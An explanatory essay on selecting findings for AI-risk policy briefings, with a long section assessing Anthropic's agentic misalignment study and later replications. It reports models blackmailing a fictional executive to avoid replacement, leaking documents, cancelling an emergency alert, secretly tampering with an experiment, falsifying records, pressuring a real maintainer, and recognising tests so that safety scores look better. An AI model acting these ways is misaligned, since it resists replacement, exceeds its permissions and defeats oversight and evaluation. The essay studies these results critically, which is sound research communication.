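# Choosing which scientific findings to communicate to policymakers, with AI risk as the main case

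## Why a briefing has to leave most findings out

A policy briefing is a short meeting or document in which someone who knows a subject explains it to someone who makes policy on it. Policymakers include legislators, ministers, and the officials and staff who draft and enforce the rules. A finding is a specific result of research, not an opinion, a forecast or a recommendation. Scientists, civil servants, companies and campaign groups all brief policymakers, and they all know more findings than they can pass on, so someone has to pick a few.

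AI risk is the harm that artificial intelligence might do, either because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. It is a hard case of this problem because the research moves quickly, the companies that build the systems have a financial stake in what governments conclude, and few policymakers have followed the subject closely.

### The people in the room and the time they have

Some of the most detailed figures on such briefings come from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI systems. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser García Martínez, describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), about as many were in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland,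 Wales and Northern Ireland. The briefing took 45 minutes.

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI. Their engagement was mostly limited to occasionally using a chatbot such as ChatGPT for small jobs, like help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but hardly any of these offices can spare someone to read up on AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems. A member of a devolved legislature has two to four. Members of the Lords often have fewer, and some have none.

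The 80 to 85% figure is an adviser's estimate from conversations, and it comes from a campaign group that offers briefings and so has an interest in showing that legislators need them. It also covers only people who agreed to a meeting. ControlAI first approached parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI, so the average legislator may have known even less. But the last of these meetings took place in May 2025, and familiarity has probably risen since. The staff numbers are more reliable because they don't depend on anybody's view of AI.

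Policymakers are also more familiar with some AI risks than others. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS judge that policymakers increasingly know about misuse but know less about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend.

A forty-five-minute meeting has room for four findings if the legislator talks for half of it and each finding takes five minutes to explain because half the words in it are new. Letting the legislator talk is a reasonable use of the time, since the parliamentarians whom ControlAI met valued the chance to ask basic questions. García Martínez's own pitch includes fewer findings. Its empirical evidence is one research paper, on AI models that schemed (worked towards a goal while hiding this from the people in charge), and a video that covers the main results in under two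 minutes. García Martínez notes that newer studies could serve as well. Much of the rest of the pitch consists of warnings from famous scientists and company heads, opinion polls, press articles, and comparisons with the safety rules for bridges, drugs and aircraft.

Briefings are limited by memory as well as time. Legislators who take a position have to defend it to colleagues and constituents in their own words, and García Martínez found that they are reluctant to speak about something they cannot easily recall. This suggests that a dense briefing can fail even when legislators follow every step and are convinced at the time, if they have forgotten the argument by the following week.

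The experience of Angela McLean, the UK government's chief science adviser, suggests that putting the remaining findings in a written report isn't enough. McLean, who is not campaigning for a cause, said in a talk covered by Rice University's *Why governments need science advice* that senior officials don't have time to read everything that lands on their desks. She put writing reports at about 10% of the work. The rest is taking the report to the people who ought to use it, which again means a short meeting.

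Paul Cairney, a political scientist, and Richard Kwiatkowski, a psychologist, explain in their 2017 article *How to communicate effectively with policymakers* why more evidence often doesn't help. People who face too much information fall back on shortcuts. Some are deliberate, such as relying on a few trusted sources, while others come from emotion and habit. Cairney and Kwiatkowski therefore advise researchers not to bombard policymakers with evidence. Their point also answers the worry that leaving findings out is a kind of censorship, because a policymaker who receives forty findings will still act on only three or four, the ones that happened to catch their eye.

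### Three tests for a sound finding

One way to choose is to put three questions to each finding, with a particular policymaker in mind.

- The novelty test is the question whether the audience already knows the finding.
- The belief test is the question whether the audience will accept the finding when this speaker reports it.
- The benefit test is the question whether knowing the finding would help the audience decide better.

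A finding belongs in a briefing when the audience does not already know it, would believe it and could use it. The research must also support it well enough to present.

A flood example shows how a finding can pass some of the tests and fail others. Suppose surveyors have found that the only road to a riverside care home floods two hours before the building does. A flood warning is out for tonight, and the manager must decide when to move the residents. If the manager is new to the job and hears the finding from the county's flood engineer, it passes all three tests. It also matters a great deal, because a manager who waits until water reaches the building will be too late to use the road.

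The same finding may not help a different manager. One who got stuck on that road in the last flood would believe it and needs it, but already knows it, so it fails the novelty test. Another first hears it from a salesman for a private ambulance firm, suspects a sales trick and ignores it. This failure of belief matters because the finding was both new and useful to that manager. A third moved everyone out this morning, so although the finding is new to this manager and credible, there is no decision left tonight that it could improve.

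An unsound finding does the most damage when it passes the other three tests, so soundness has to come before them rather than be weighed against them. If the surveyors misread their instruments and the building in fact floods first, the manager who already knew the road would shrug, and the one who distrusted the salesman would come to no harm. The first manager would be in danger, because he did not know, believed the engineer and planned the evening around the finding.

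As the flood example shows, the test results depend as much on the listener as on the finding. They also depend on the field. For a legislator who has used ChatGPT to draft a speech but has read little about AI, nearly every result in AI safety research is new. The novelty test removes almost nothing, so most of the cuts have to come from the belief and benefit tests. For an official who works on AI full time, most of the cuts may well come from the novelty test instead.

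### Where the tests come from

The benefit and novelty tests draw most on the work of Baruch Fischhoff, who studies decisions and risk at Carnegie Mellon University. In an article for the science news site SciDev.Net, he describes four steps for scientists who want to be useful to people outside their field.

1. Let people talk about the decisions they face, until the scientist can paraphrase them and hear back: "Yes, you understand us."
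2. Go through the science and pick out the few facts that these people most need, from the many that it would be nice for them to know.
3. Consult research on how best to convey facts of that kind. (Numbers, for instance, work better than words for probabilities.)
4. Draft the message, ask people to think aloud as they read it, and revise until they understand it well enough to make a sound choice.

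Fischhoff starts from the decision, and this order matters. A scientist who starts from the research will tend to ask which results are important, and importance to other scientists is a poor guide to what a minister needs. In the second step, Fischhoff also warns against telling people what they already know, because it wastes their time and makes them trust the speaker somewhat less.

*Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023), published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a five-step method for learning what an audience knows and writing a message for it. Communicators first identify the science that bears on the audience's decision. They then draw it as an influence diagram, a chart in which arrows link the factors that affect the outcome. Next they interview members of the audience about those factors and compare the answers with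 the chart. They write and test a message only after making this comparison.

The comparison often turns up something unexpected. In a study of radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, people assumed that it contaminated a home permanently, as toxic waste contaminates a dump, when in fact householders can readily fix the problem. A leaflet of careful statistics about radon's dangers would not have corrected that mistake, which bears most directly on whether people do anything about radon. Experts can also be missing information. In Kenya, food safety experts who favoured a disinfectant dip for poultry had not realised that shoppers avoided the treated birds for fear of the chemicals.

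These steps help less when the listener understands the message but does not believe it. The main source on this problem is the political scientist Arthur Lupia. His *Communicating science in politicized environments* (2013) traces the failures of science communication to two causes. People have less attention to give than scientists expect, and politicised settings change how they decide whom to believe. *Communicating science persuasively* (Rosegrant, 2013), a university profile of Lupia, summarises the remedy: the speaker must first win attention with something concrete and immediate, then show both expertise and interests in common with the audience.

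The three tests combine ideas from these sources, so no single author deserves credit for the set. A rival set comes from scholars who study how science reaches governments, who have long held that research is most effective when it is credible, relevant and legitimate. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, a study of urban water policy with more than seventy interviews, objects that these three criteria reflect the concerns of scientists. The policymakers' own experience pointed to applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility.

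Two of those four, applicability and timing, fit the tests easily because both are close to benefit. A finding that arrives after a vote can't help anyone decide how to vote, and Cairney and Kwiatkowski also tell researchers to look for the right moment. Accessibility concerns how to present a finding once it is on the list. Comprehensiveness is harder to fit because it seems to conflict with leaving most findings out. Perhaps the best a briefer can do is consider the whole body of research when choosing, and have the longer version ready for anyone who asks.

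### Informing and persuading

The phrase "decide better" in the benefit test can hide a serious disagreement about whose standards define "better". Which standards apply depends on whether the briefer wants to inform or to persuade.

Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, distinguish persuasive communication, which steers the audience towards a particular course of action, from informative communication, which supports a decision without steering it. Informing people means giving a balanced account of harms and benefits, stating the uncertainties and heading off misunderstandings. The success of persuasion can be measured by counting how many people did what the message urged, while judging whether a message informed people requires finding out whether they understood it, found it trustworthy and were helped by it in deciding.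 Understanding also means more than recall. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people who remembered only that the R number was 4 had learned little, because they needed to understand that the epidemic was growing very fast and how sure scientists were of this.

By these definitions, ControlAI's briefings do some of each. García Martínez wants legislators to understand the issue and thinks charm alone is not enough, but each meeting also leads up to a request. Parliamentarians are too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so García Martínez looks for tangible signs of success, above all public support for the campaign. One in three of the lawmakers gave it, acknowledging a concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation. That is an impressive result for a campaign, but it is very weak evidence of how well they understood the issue, since a legislator could sign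 with only a vague impression of danger or decline after following every point.

The same double purpose can shape the research itself. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team on the AI company's staged exercise in which a model resorted to blackmail. The team member said they wanted a story for policymakers that was vivid enough to make the risk of misalignment feel real to people who had never considered it. It is unclear whether this counts as informing or persuading. Lupia's work on attention offers some defence of the approach, since a result that nobody notices informs nobody, but a vivid result is not necessarily important to the decision. Someone trying to inform could use the same experiment, but would need to make clear that the scenario was staged and ask whether the policymaker would learn more from a less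 vivid result.

The word "persuade" has two meanings here. Lupia uses it to mean getting people to accept what the science shows, and he explicitly rejects spin. Schneider and colleagues use it to mean pushing people towards an action. An informer has to persuade in Lupia's sense, or the finding fails the belief test, but can do so without recommending any policy.

Schneider and colleagues suggest choosing between the two aims by asking whether the audience has time to weigh evidence, whether it has agreed to be persuaded, and whether there is an ethical duty to inform. In their earthquake example, people have time to think about a forecast of the chance of a damaging earthquake over the next seven days, but not about an alert that arrives seconds before the shaking. Most briefings, like the forecast, allow time to weigh evidence. Consent is harder to judge. A legislator who accepts a meeting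 with a campaign group can expect some advocacy, but a minister who consults the government's own science adviser has not agreed to be persuaded.

Researchers at Cambridge's Winton Centre, which specialised in communicating evidence, compared persuasive messages about policy with balanced versions of the same information. Audiences found the balanced versions more trustworthy, especially people with more sceptical views. But greater trust may not lead to action, and ControlAI's one in three shows that a direct request can get results. Neither piece of evidence settles which approach does more to change policy.

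The choice between informing and persuading settles how a briefer should carry out each later step. The National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017) lists the lack of clear goals among the barriers that communicators themselves create, and this lack causes problems as soon as a briefer starts choosing findings. Suppose a briefer who favours a new AI regulator knows of a sound result that weakens the case for one. A briefer who aims to inform should present the result if it could change the decision, while one who aims to persuade can leave it out without saying anything false. The aim also affects which caveats, the statements that limit what a finding shows, stay in the briefing. An informer keeps those that bear on the decision, and a persuader is tempted to keep only those that don't weaken the case. After the meeting, the informer checks what the policymaker understood,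 while the persuader counts signatures of support.

An informer and a persuader may disagree about whether the same meeting went well. McLean describes her job as making sure that government has excellent advice when it decides, and adds, "I cannot make them use that advice." If a minister understands the findings, weighs them against cost and public opinion, and decides against the regulator, only the informer has succeeded.

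## Checking that a finding is sound enough to present

Most people who brief policymakers can't rerun an experiment, and they often have only a day or two to decide whether to mention one. They can still ask these five questions about it, in order.

1. What exactly is the claim?
2. What did the researchers test?
3. Does the test support the claim?
4. Who produced the result, and what do they stand to gain?
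5. Has anyone repeated it, and what did they find?

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend the first three to policymakers in *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). They wrote it because AI companies often test a system on a narrow task and then announce a broad ability such as "reasoning".

### Matching the claim to the test

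Some claims concern things that a test can measure directly, such as how accurately a model does arithmetic. Others concern abstractions, such as intelligence, and need far more support, because someone first has to show that the test captures the abstraction at all. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with GPQA, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Even experts with doctorates get only 65% of them right. A high score could lead people to make any of these claims:

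| Claim about the AI model | How well a high GPQA score supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| It accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly supports it | Clear guidance on how to read the score |
| It accurately answers graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Supports it only in part | Other fields, such as medicine, and open-ended questions |
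| It reasons at graduate level in general | Largely fails to support it | Other kinds of reasoning, and tasks outside science |

A higher score would add little support for the broader claims. Even a model that answered all 448 questions correctly would have answered only multiple-choice questions in three sciences. It might also reason well about philosophy, but evidence for that has to come from other tests.

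A briefer should also ask how closely the test resembles real use. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about work at the think tank RAND, Wei ranks types of tests by realism. Multiple-choice benchmarks like GPQA are the least realistic, followed by open-ended questions, long tasks with many steps, and finally trials that measure how much an AI model helps people do something. Each type takes more money, time and expertise than the one before, so most of the results that reach a briefer will probably come from the less realistic tests.

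Popular versions of a result often leave out how the researchers got it. In one much-repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 posed as a blind person while trying to hire a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly they hinted that the model should lie.

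### Interests and repetition

A finding needs the closest checking when its source stands to gain from it, though that interest does not make the finding false. For example, a company benefits from reporting that its product is safe. There is some reason to believe a company that reports a fault in its product, because the report usually hurts the company. Wei says that RAND's evaluation teams stay financially independent of the AI industry, partly to protect their reputation with policymakers.

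Telling a tendency from an accident requires seeing whether the behavior is repeated. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's good serve out. The player may be cheating or may have misjudged the ball, and nobody can know which without seeing whether it keeps happening.

### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment", in which AI agents (models that act through tools such as email) take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Briefers have shown the study to many policymakers. It is a good case for the five checks because it is memorable and easy to overstate.

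Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. In the best-known scenario, a model working for a fictional company read in the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that an executive was having an affair. The model could accept the replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, which Nolan calls the lowest rate. But the news site iAfrica reports lower rates for models that Anthropic ran on adapted versions of the scenario: 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for its o4-mini. Anthropic had left o3 and o4-mini out of the main results because they misread the prompts. A briefer who relied only on Nolan's story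 could have told a minister that every model tested resorted to blackmail in at least 79% of runs.

In another scenario, the models could leak confidential documents. All 16 did so at least sometimes, according to the think tank LawAI, but the rates ranged from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others. In a third scenario, most models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived".

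The researchers acknowledged that the whole study was limited because they had deliberately given the models few options and forced them to choose between failing and causing harm. Real workplaces usually offer other options, such as raising an objection with a manager.

Anthropic's broadest claim was that such consistent results across developers pointed to a fundamental risk from AI agents and not to one company's quirk. The test supports ruling out a quirk of one company, since models from five developers blackmailed at high rates. Calling the risk "fundamental" is an interpretation, because a shared weakness in 2025 training methods could produce the same pattern. LawAI goes further and concludes that a conflict between a model's goal and the user's is "sufficient" for the model to engage in subterfuge. But by LawAI's own figures, in 96% of runs Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not leak the documents,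 so the conflict was not sufficient for that model.

Anthropic had interests both for and against publishing this result. It reported a serious fault in its own flagship product, which companies seldom do lightly. But Claude had already made headlines for blackmail, and Nolan writes that the new research was meant to show that the problem was not unique to Claude. The wish for a vivid story to show policymakers, which Willison quotes, was another reason to publish. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* notes that one of the researchers, Aengus Lynch, was a doctoral student from outside the company, but his involvement falls well short of making the study independent. These interests are a reason to ask how the company chose the scenario, though not to doubt the percentages.

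### The critics and the replies

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were thrilled when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". They lost their excitement after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs.

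"Lessons from a Chimp" objects that research on AI scheming leans on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and uses words like "willing" and "pretending" that the results do not justify. The objection about anecdotes applies poorly to Anthropic's blackmail study, which reported rates across many runs and models.

The objection about theory is more serious. If researchers give a model a goal and build a story in which blackmail is the obvious way to reach it, the model may just be following the story. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with a dull story. If a model is told to recommend one dessert and then given information that another is better, it might switch between the two, and nobody would call that dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues think the study shows that models can produce blackmail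 but reveals little about how readily models would do so in less contrived situations.

Anthropic's best defence is that this was a stress test, like loading a beam until it cracks, rather than an estimate of how often models blackmail people. One clear failure, even in an odd setting, is enough to refute the belief that safety training makes models refuse to blackmail people. The critics are also a little unfair when they write that the researchers "admit" the scenario's limits in supplementary materials, because Nolan was already quoting those limits in June 2025.

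The dispute over language is harder to settle. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. But a company that gives an AI agent access to its email bears the consequences of whatever part the agent plays. The company needs to know whether the agent would start playing that part during ordinary work, and the experiment cannot show this.

The critics accept that AI changes fast enough to justify publishing some early results before every control is in place, but they think the field puts too much emphasis on speed. A preliminary result can therefore be worth presenting, provided the briefer calls it preliminary.

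### What later tests found

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never blackmailed anyone in this test. The company now thinks that the behaviour came mostly from the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and that later safety training did too little to discourage blackmail by agents because it consisted mainly of chat conversations without tools. If that is right, the 2025 study found a gap that at least one developer could largely close, and the word "fundamental" looks too strong.

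A perfect score is less reassuring if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the safety testing document released with the model, omits the full results for this reason. Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly, but it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the result to show how it would act in a real emergency. This admission deserves weight because it went against the company's interest. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, also found that the related model Sonnet 4.5 was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests.

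*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a model's recognition of a test can affect the result. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. That is still far below Opus 4's 96%, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5's improvement is mostly real but that the 0% score exaggerates it.

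Training can also be too close to the test. Anthropic brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero by training it on artificial scenarios similar to the test. In very different situations, the model still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models, which had broader training.

Other researchers repeated part of the study in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026). They reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on models from several companies, and none of the 48 responses took the harmful action. The sample is small, so even a true rate of 6% would produce no harmful actions about one time in twenty. The researchers conclude that a real test will need harder, less public scenarios.

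Lynch and colleagues looked for new scenarios and found other failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, a model working as a research agent at an AI company objected to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with it in 11 of 20 runs. One other model secretly made an unauthorised change once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs in total. In another simulation, a company founder wanted to hide a suspicious payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

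These figures cannot be used to rank the companies. The researchers were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so a low rate may mean only that they did not find a scenario that would make that model fail. They stress that the simulations are not real incidents, but they mention one real case, in which a volunteer maintainer of a software library rejected an AI agent's contribution and the agent published a personal attack to try to get the decision reversed. This case shows that an agent can put pressure on a person outside a laboratory, but not how often that happens.

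### Putting the result into a sentence

The 2025 study supports this sentence:

> "In a 2025 experiment that made AI models choose between failing and doing harm, at least one model from each of four leading companies blackmailed a fictional executive in 80% or more of its runs."

It does not support this one:

> "AI systems will blackmail people to avoid being switched off."

The shorter sentence omits the forced choice, generalizes from some models to all of them, and treats a result about fictional people as a prediction about real ones. Many people will remember something close to it. Within days of the study, Harvey (2025) made much the same claim in the headline *Anthropic Says All AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail if Need Be*.

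The supported sentence is still true in late 2026, but a minister could mistake it for a description of current models. A briefer should add that newer Claude models do not blackmail in this test, and that this may be partly because they recognise the test. The claim that developers have solved the problem fails the same checks. Anthropic writes that its methods cannot yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

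### How strong the evidence must be

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors say policymakers should pursue "highly committal" policy only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. "Highly committal" presumably means costly or hard to reverse. There is a good case for this standard because, as Salaudeen and colleagues warn, rules based on poor measurements can restrict safe systems for no benefit or create false confidence in unsafe ones.

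Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence stops governments from gathering the evidence that would meet it. They argue that the existing evidence is lopsided because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose, and that it is a poor guide to disasters that have not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before exploding on its tenth launch, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings.

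Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited evidence can justify postponing substantive rules. But they see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because requiring companies to register their models, assess risks and report incidents would give the government more evidence.

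They also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and that five of the opposing article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. Both points are reasons to read the article carefully, but neither refutes it, because a demand for evidence can be right even when it is self-serving.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and co-authors reserve the high standard for highly committal policy, and they too call for a registry and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in either. The main remaining dispute is over how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the downside of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible". That is plausible for registering a model, but less so for an independent risk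 assessment, which requires skilled staff and access to the system.

The standard of evidence for a measure should depend on what the measure costs. Suppose that a risk, if real, would cause £1 billion of damage, and that either of two measures would prevent it. A measure that costs £1 million is worth taking if the chance that the risk is real exceeds 0.1%, while one that costs £500 million is worth taking only if that chance exceeds 50%. The same study could therefore be strong enough to justify the cheaper measure but far too weak to justify the other.

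Mentioning a finding requires less evidence than acting on it. A briefer can mention a result if the briefer's wording matches what the researchers tested and the listener knows about any serious doubts. The blackmail study meets that standard. It could also help to justify requiring developers to report such test results to the government, since that rule would place a fairly small burden on developers and produce better evidence. The study could not justify banning AI agents from company email, because it does not show how often agents would cause harm there.

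A briefer who leaves out the study because it cannot support a ban has used the standard for acting to decide what to present, and so has made part of the policymaker's decision. A briefer who exaggerates the study until it seems to support a ban makes the opposite mistake, often with good intentions. Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that scheming would be so dangerous that researchers should accept almost any data as evidence of it, because letting the stakes influence how they assess evidence invites groupthink. High stakes can be a good reason to act on weak evidence, but the briefer still has to say that the evidence is weak.

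## Finding out what the policymaker already knows

After checking that a finding is sound, a briefer's next question is whether the policymaker already knows it. Briefers who misjudge this spend ten minutes on something the policymaker read last week, or skip a basic fact that the policymaker has never heard and needs in order to follow the rest of the meeting.

### Why experts guess badly

Experts often judge what an audience needs by imagining themselves in it. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013), in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, explain that this works well between colleagues but fails with non-experts, because specialised knowledge feels obvious after years of practice and experts may no longer remember what it was like to lack it. Experts' vocabulary also causes misunderstanding. Engineers call a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year a "100-year flood",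 and people take the phrase to mean something more likely and more predictable. Neither the phrase nor the percentage tells people what they most want to know, which is how much water will end up in the house.

Morgan and Fischhoff write in Issues in Science and Technology that people generally overestimate how well they understand one another, and that the error grows as their backgrounds diverge. Teachers get some correction from blank faces and wrong exam answers, but a briefer talking to a polite legislator gets very little feedback.

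Inferential distance is the number of steps between what an audience accepts and the claim being explained. Yudkowsky writes in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007) that explainers usually go back one step when they need to go back two or more. A biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because physicists have learned from the history of their subject to take simplicity seriously. Someone without that training finds the argument only mildly interesting and thinks the biologist is arrogant for being so certain.

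Yudkowsky suggests that people expect short inferential distances because their ancestors lived in small bands without writing, where everyone shared the same background knowledge. That is speculation, but the advice doesn't depend on it.

Consider the finding that a model's perfect score on a safety test may be too flattering because the model recognised the test. To follow it, a legislator has to accept four things:

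1. Developers train a model on a huge body of text and do not write its behaviour line by line.
2. They therefore can't look up what it will do, and have to test it.
3. A model can sometimes tell a test from real use.
4. A good score may then show only how the model behaves in tests.

A legislator who thinks that engineers write a rule for every situation has not got past step 1, and will take step 3 for either a programming trick or science fiction. The finding passes the novelty test for this legislator, but it requires three other explanations, which could take up much of the meeting. It is therefore often more useful to explain the missing premise than the latest result.

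### Before the meeting

Some of the checking takes only an hour at a desk. García Martínez recommends looking up a parliamentarian's role, campaigns and past involvement with AI. In the UK, anyone can search Hansard, the official parliamentary record, by keyword and read everything a member has said in Parliament.

A keyword search can miss concerns expressed in other words. CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, searched 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI for exact phrases and found "takeover" in only one. After CeSIA's head published *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a reader had an AI model check each submission for its meaning, and it identified 108 (7%) that raised loss of control or something close to it. CeSIA's head accepted that the search for "takeover" had been too narrow, though only about ten submissions went as far as extinction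 or human disempowerment. A briefer who searches Hansard for "misalignment" could similarly miss a member who has never used the word but has asked three questions about chatbots that ignore instructions.

Public records also leave out views that policymakers haven't expressed. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy, relies on reports by state legislative committees because officials are hard to recruit for interviews, and its researchers concede that they don't know the policymakers' personal views. A briefer who has a meeting with a policymaker can ask about those views directly.

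Surveys give a starting guess. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. Answers about specific effects of AI are more useful for choosing findings. Most officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%), so a briefer who gave a general warning about either would mostly have repeated what they already thought. About a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict.

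These figures are old, and views were changing quickly even then. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys. Knowing that someone feels uninformed also isn't enough to identify which facts they lack.

### In the meeting

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held in Washington in May and June 2023. Orpheus typically began by asking whether the staffers had questions about AI or would prefer to hear about Orpheus's work. They usually wanted Orpheus to start, which isn't surprising, because people can't ask about something they have never heard of. When staffers did ask questions, some were very basic, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones.

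It probably works better to ask what someone has heard about a subject. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom describe interviews that opened with "What have you heard about smart meters?" Utility companies were installing the meters so that they could charge more for electricity at peak hours. Interviewees liked the meters but expected them to show how much power each appliance used and suggest ways to save. If the interviewers had begun by explaining what the meters were for, they would have corrected this misunderstanding without discovering it.

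A briefer on AI might ask, "How do you think a company decides what its chatbot will refuse to do?" The answer will soon show whether the legislator imagines engineers writing rules, but the briefer has to wait for it. According to Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, subject experts find it especially hard to hold back from teaching, perhaps because they care so much about the subject.

Legislators reveal some beliefs only when they disagree with the briefer. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company's AI system posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it, since that is what boards are for. García Martínez advises briefers to ask for the reasoning behind a vague "That won't happen" rather than accept it, and suggests replying, "Do you think boards always function perfectly to prevent harm?"

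That reply makes an argument in the form of a question. Nearly everyone will say no, and the briefer will learn nothing. The briefer would learn more by asking what the board would see, and when. The legislator might believe that the law requires developers to show boards their safety tests, or might have sat on a company board and know something the briefer doesn't.

García Martínez encountered other beliefs that can derail a conversation. Some people assume an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Research on scheming would probably have seemed pointless to that staffer, who first needed to see what the best models could do.

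### The mental models method

Morgan and Fischhoff describe a systematic way to do this kind of questioning and learn what an audience knows. Researchers call it the mental models method, after people's ideas about how things happen, and Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom explain it in enough detail for others to use.

1. **Expert model.** Researchers review the literature and convene a panel of experts to establish what people need to know for a particular decision.
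2. **Open interviews.** Interviewers start with a question as broad as "Tell us about climate change" and become more specific only when people run out of things to say. Ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to capture the most common beliefs. Individual interviews work better than focus groups, in which people tend to keep quiet about beliefs that the others don't share.
3. **Survey.** A larger sample shows how common each belief is and which beliefs go with which decisions. People mark statements true or false and say how sure they are, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. A confident mistake needs correcting, and a correct answer that was nearly a guess needs reinforcing.
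4. **Comparison.** At least two people independently check the interviews against the expert model. The gaps and misconceptions they find become the content of the message, and anything relevant that the experts had overlooked goes into the expert model.
5. **Trial.** After testing drafts on members of the audience, researchers run a randomised trial to see whether the message improves understanding and decisions.

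Researchers used this approach to study public views of carbon capture, which stores carbon dioxide from coal-fired power stations deep underground. Experts thought it could be part of a low-carbon electricity supply. Interviewees associated it with nuclear waste, worried about long-term damage to nature, and preferred wind and solar power. They also had mistaken beliefs about the alternatives, for example that nuclear power stations emit carbon dioxide and that solar power is free.

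The existing leaflets promoted carbon capture alone, so they couldn't correct those mistakes or help people compare the options. New materials described the main low-carbon technologies together and addressed the common errors. People who read them showed some willingness to accept carbon capture as one technology among several. This result is modest and doesn't show that they understood the options better. But a briefer who asked people only about carbon capture would have missed their mistakes about the other technologies.

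The method has produced firmer results elsewhere. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom report that a sexual health DVD designed this way made teenage girls less likely to have caught an infection six months later.

Applications to officials are harder to find. *Flash Flood Risks and Warning Decisions* (2015) describes interviews with forecasters, broadcasters and public officials in Boulder, Colorado, who all make decisions when a flood threatens. The researchers concluded that these professionals needed a clearer shared understanding of flood risks and their own warning system. Even people whose job includes handling a risk can understand it differently from one another.

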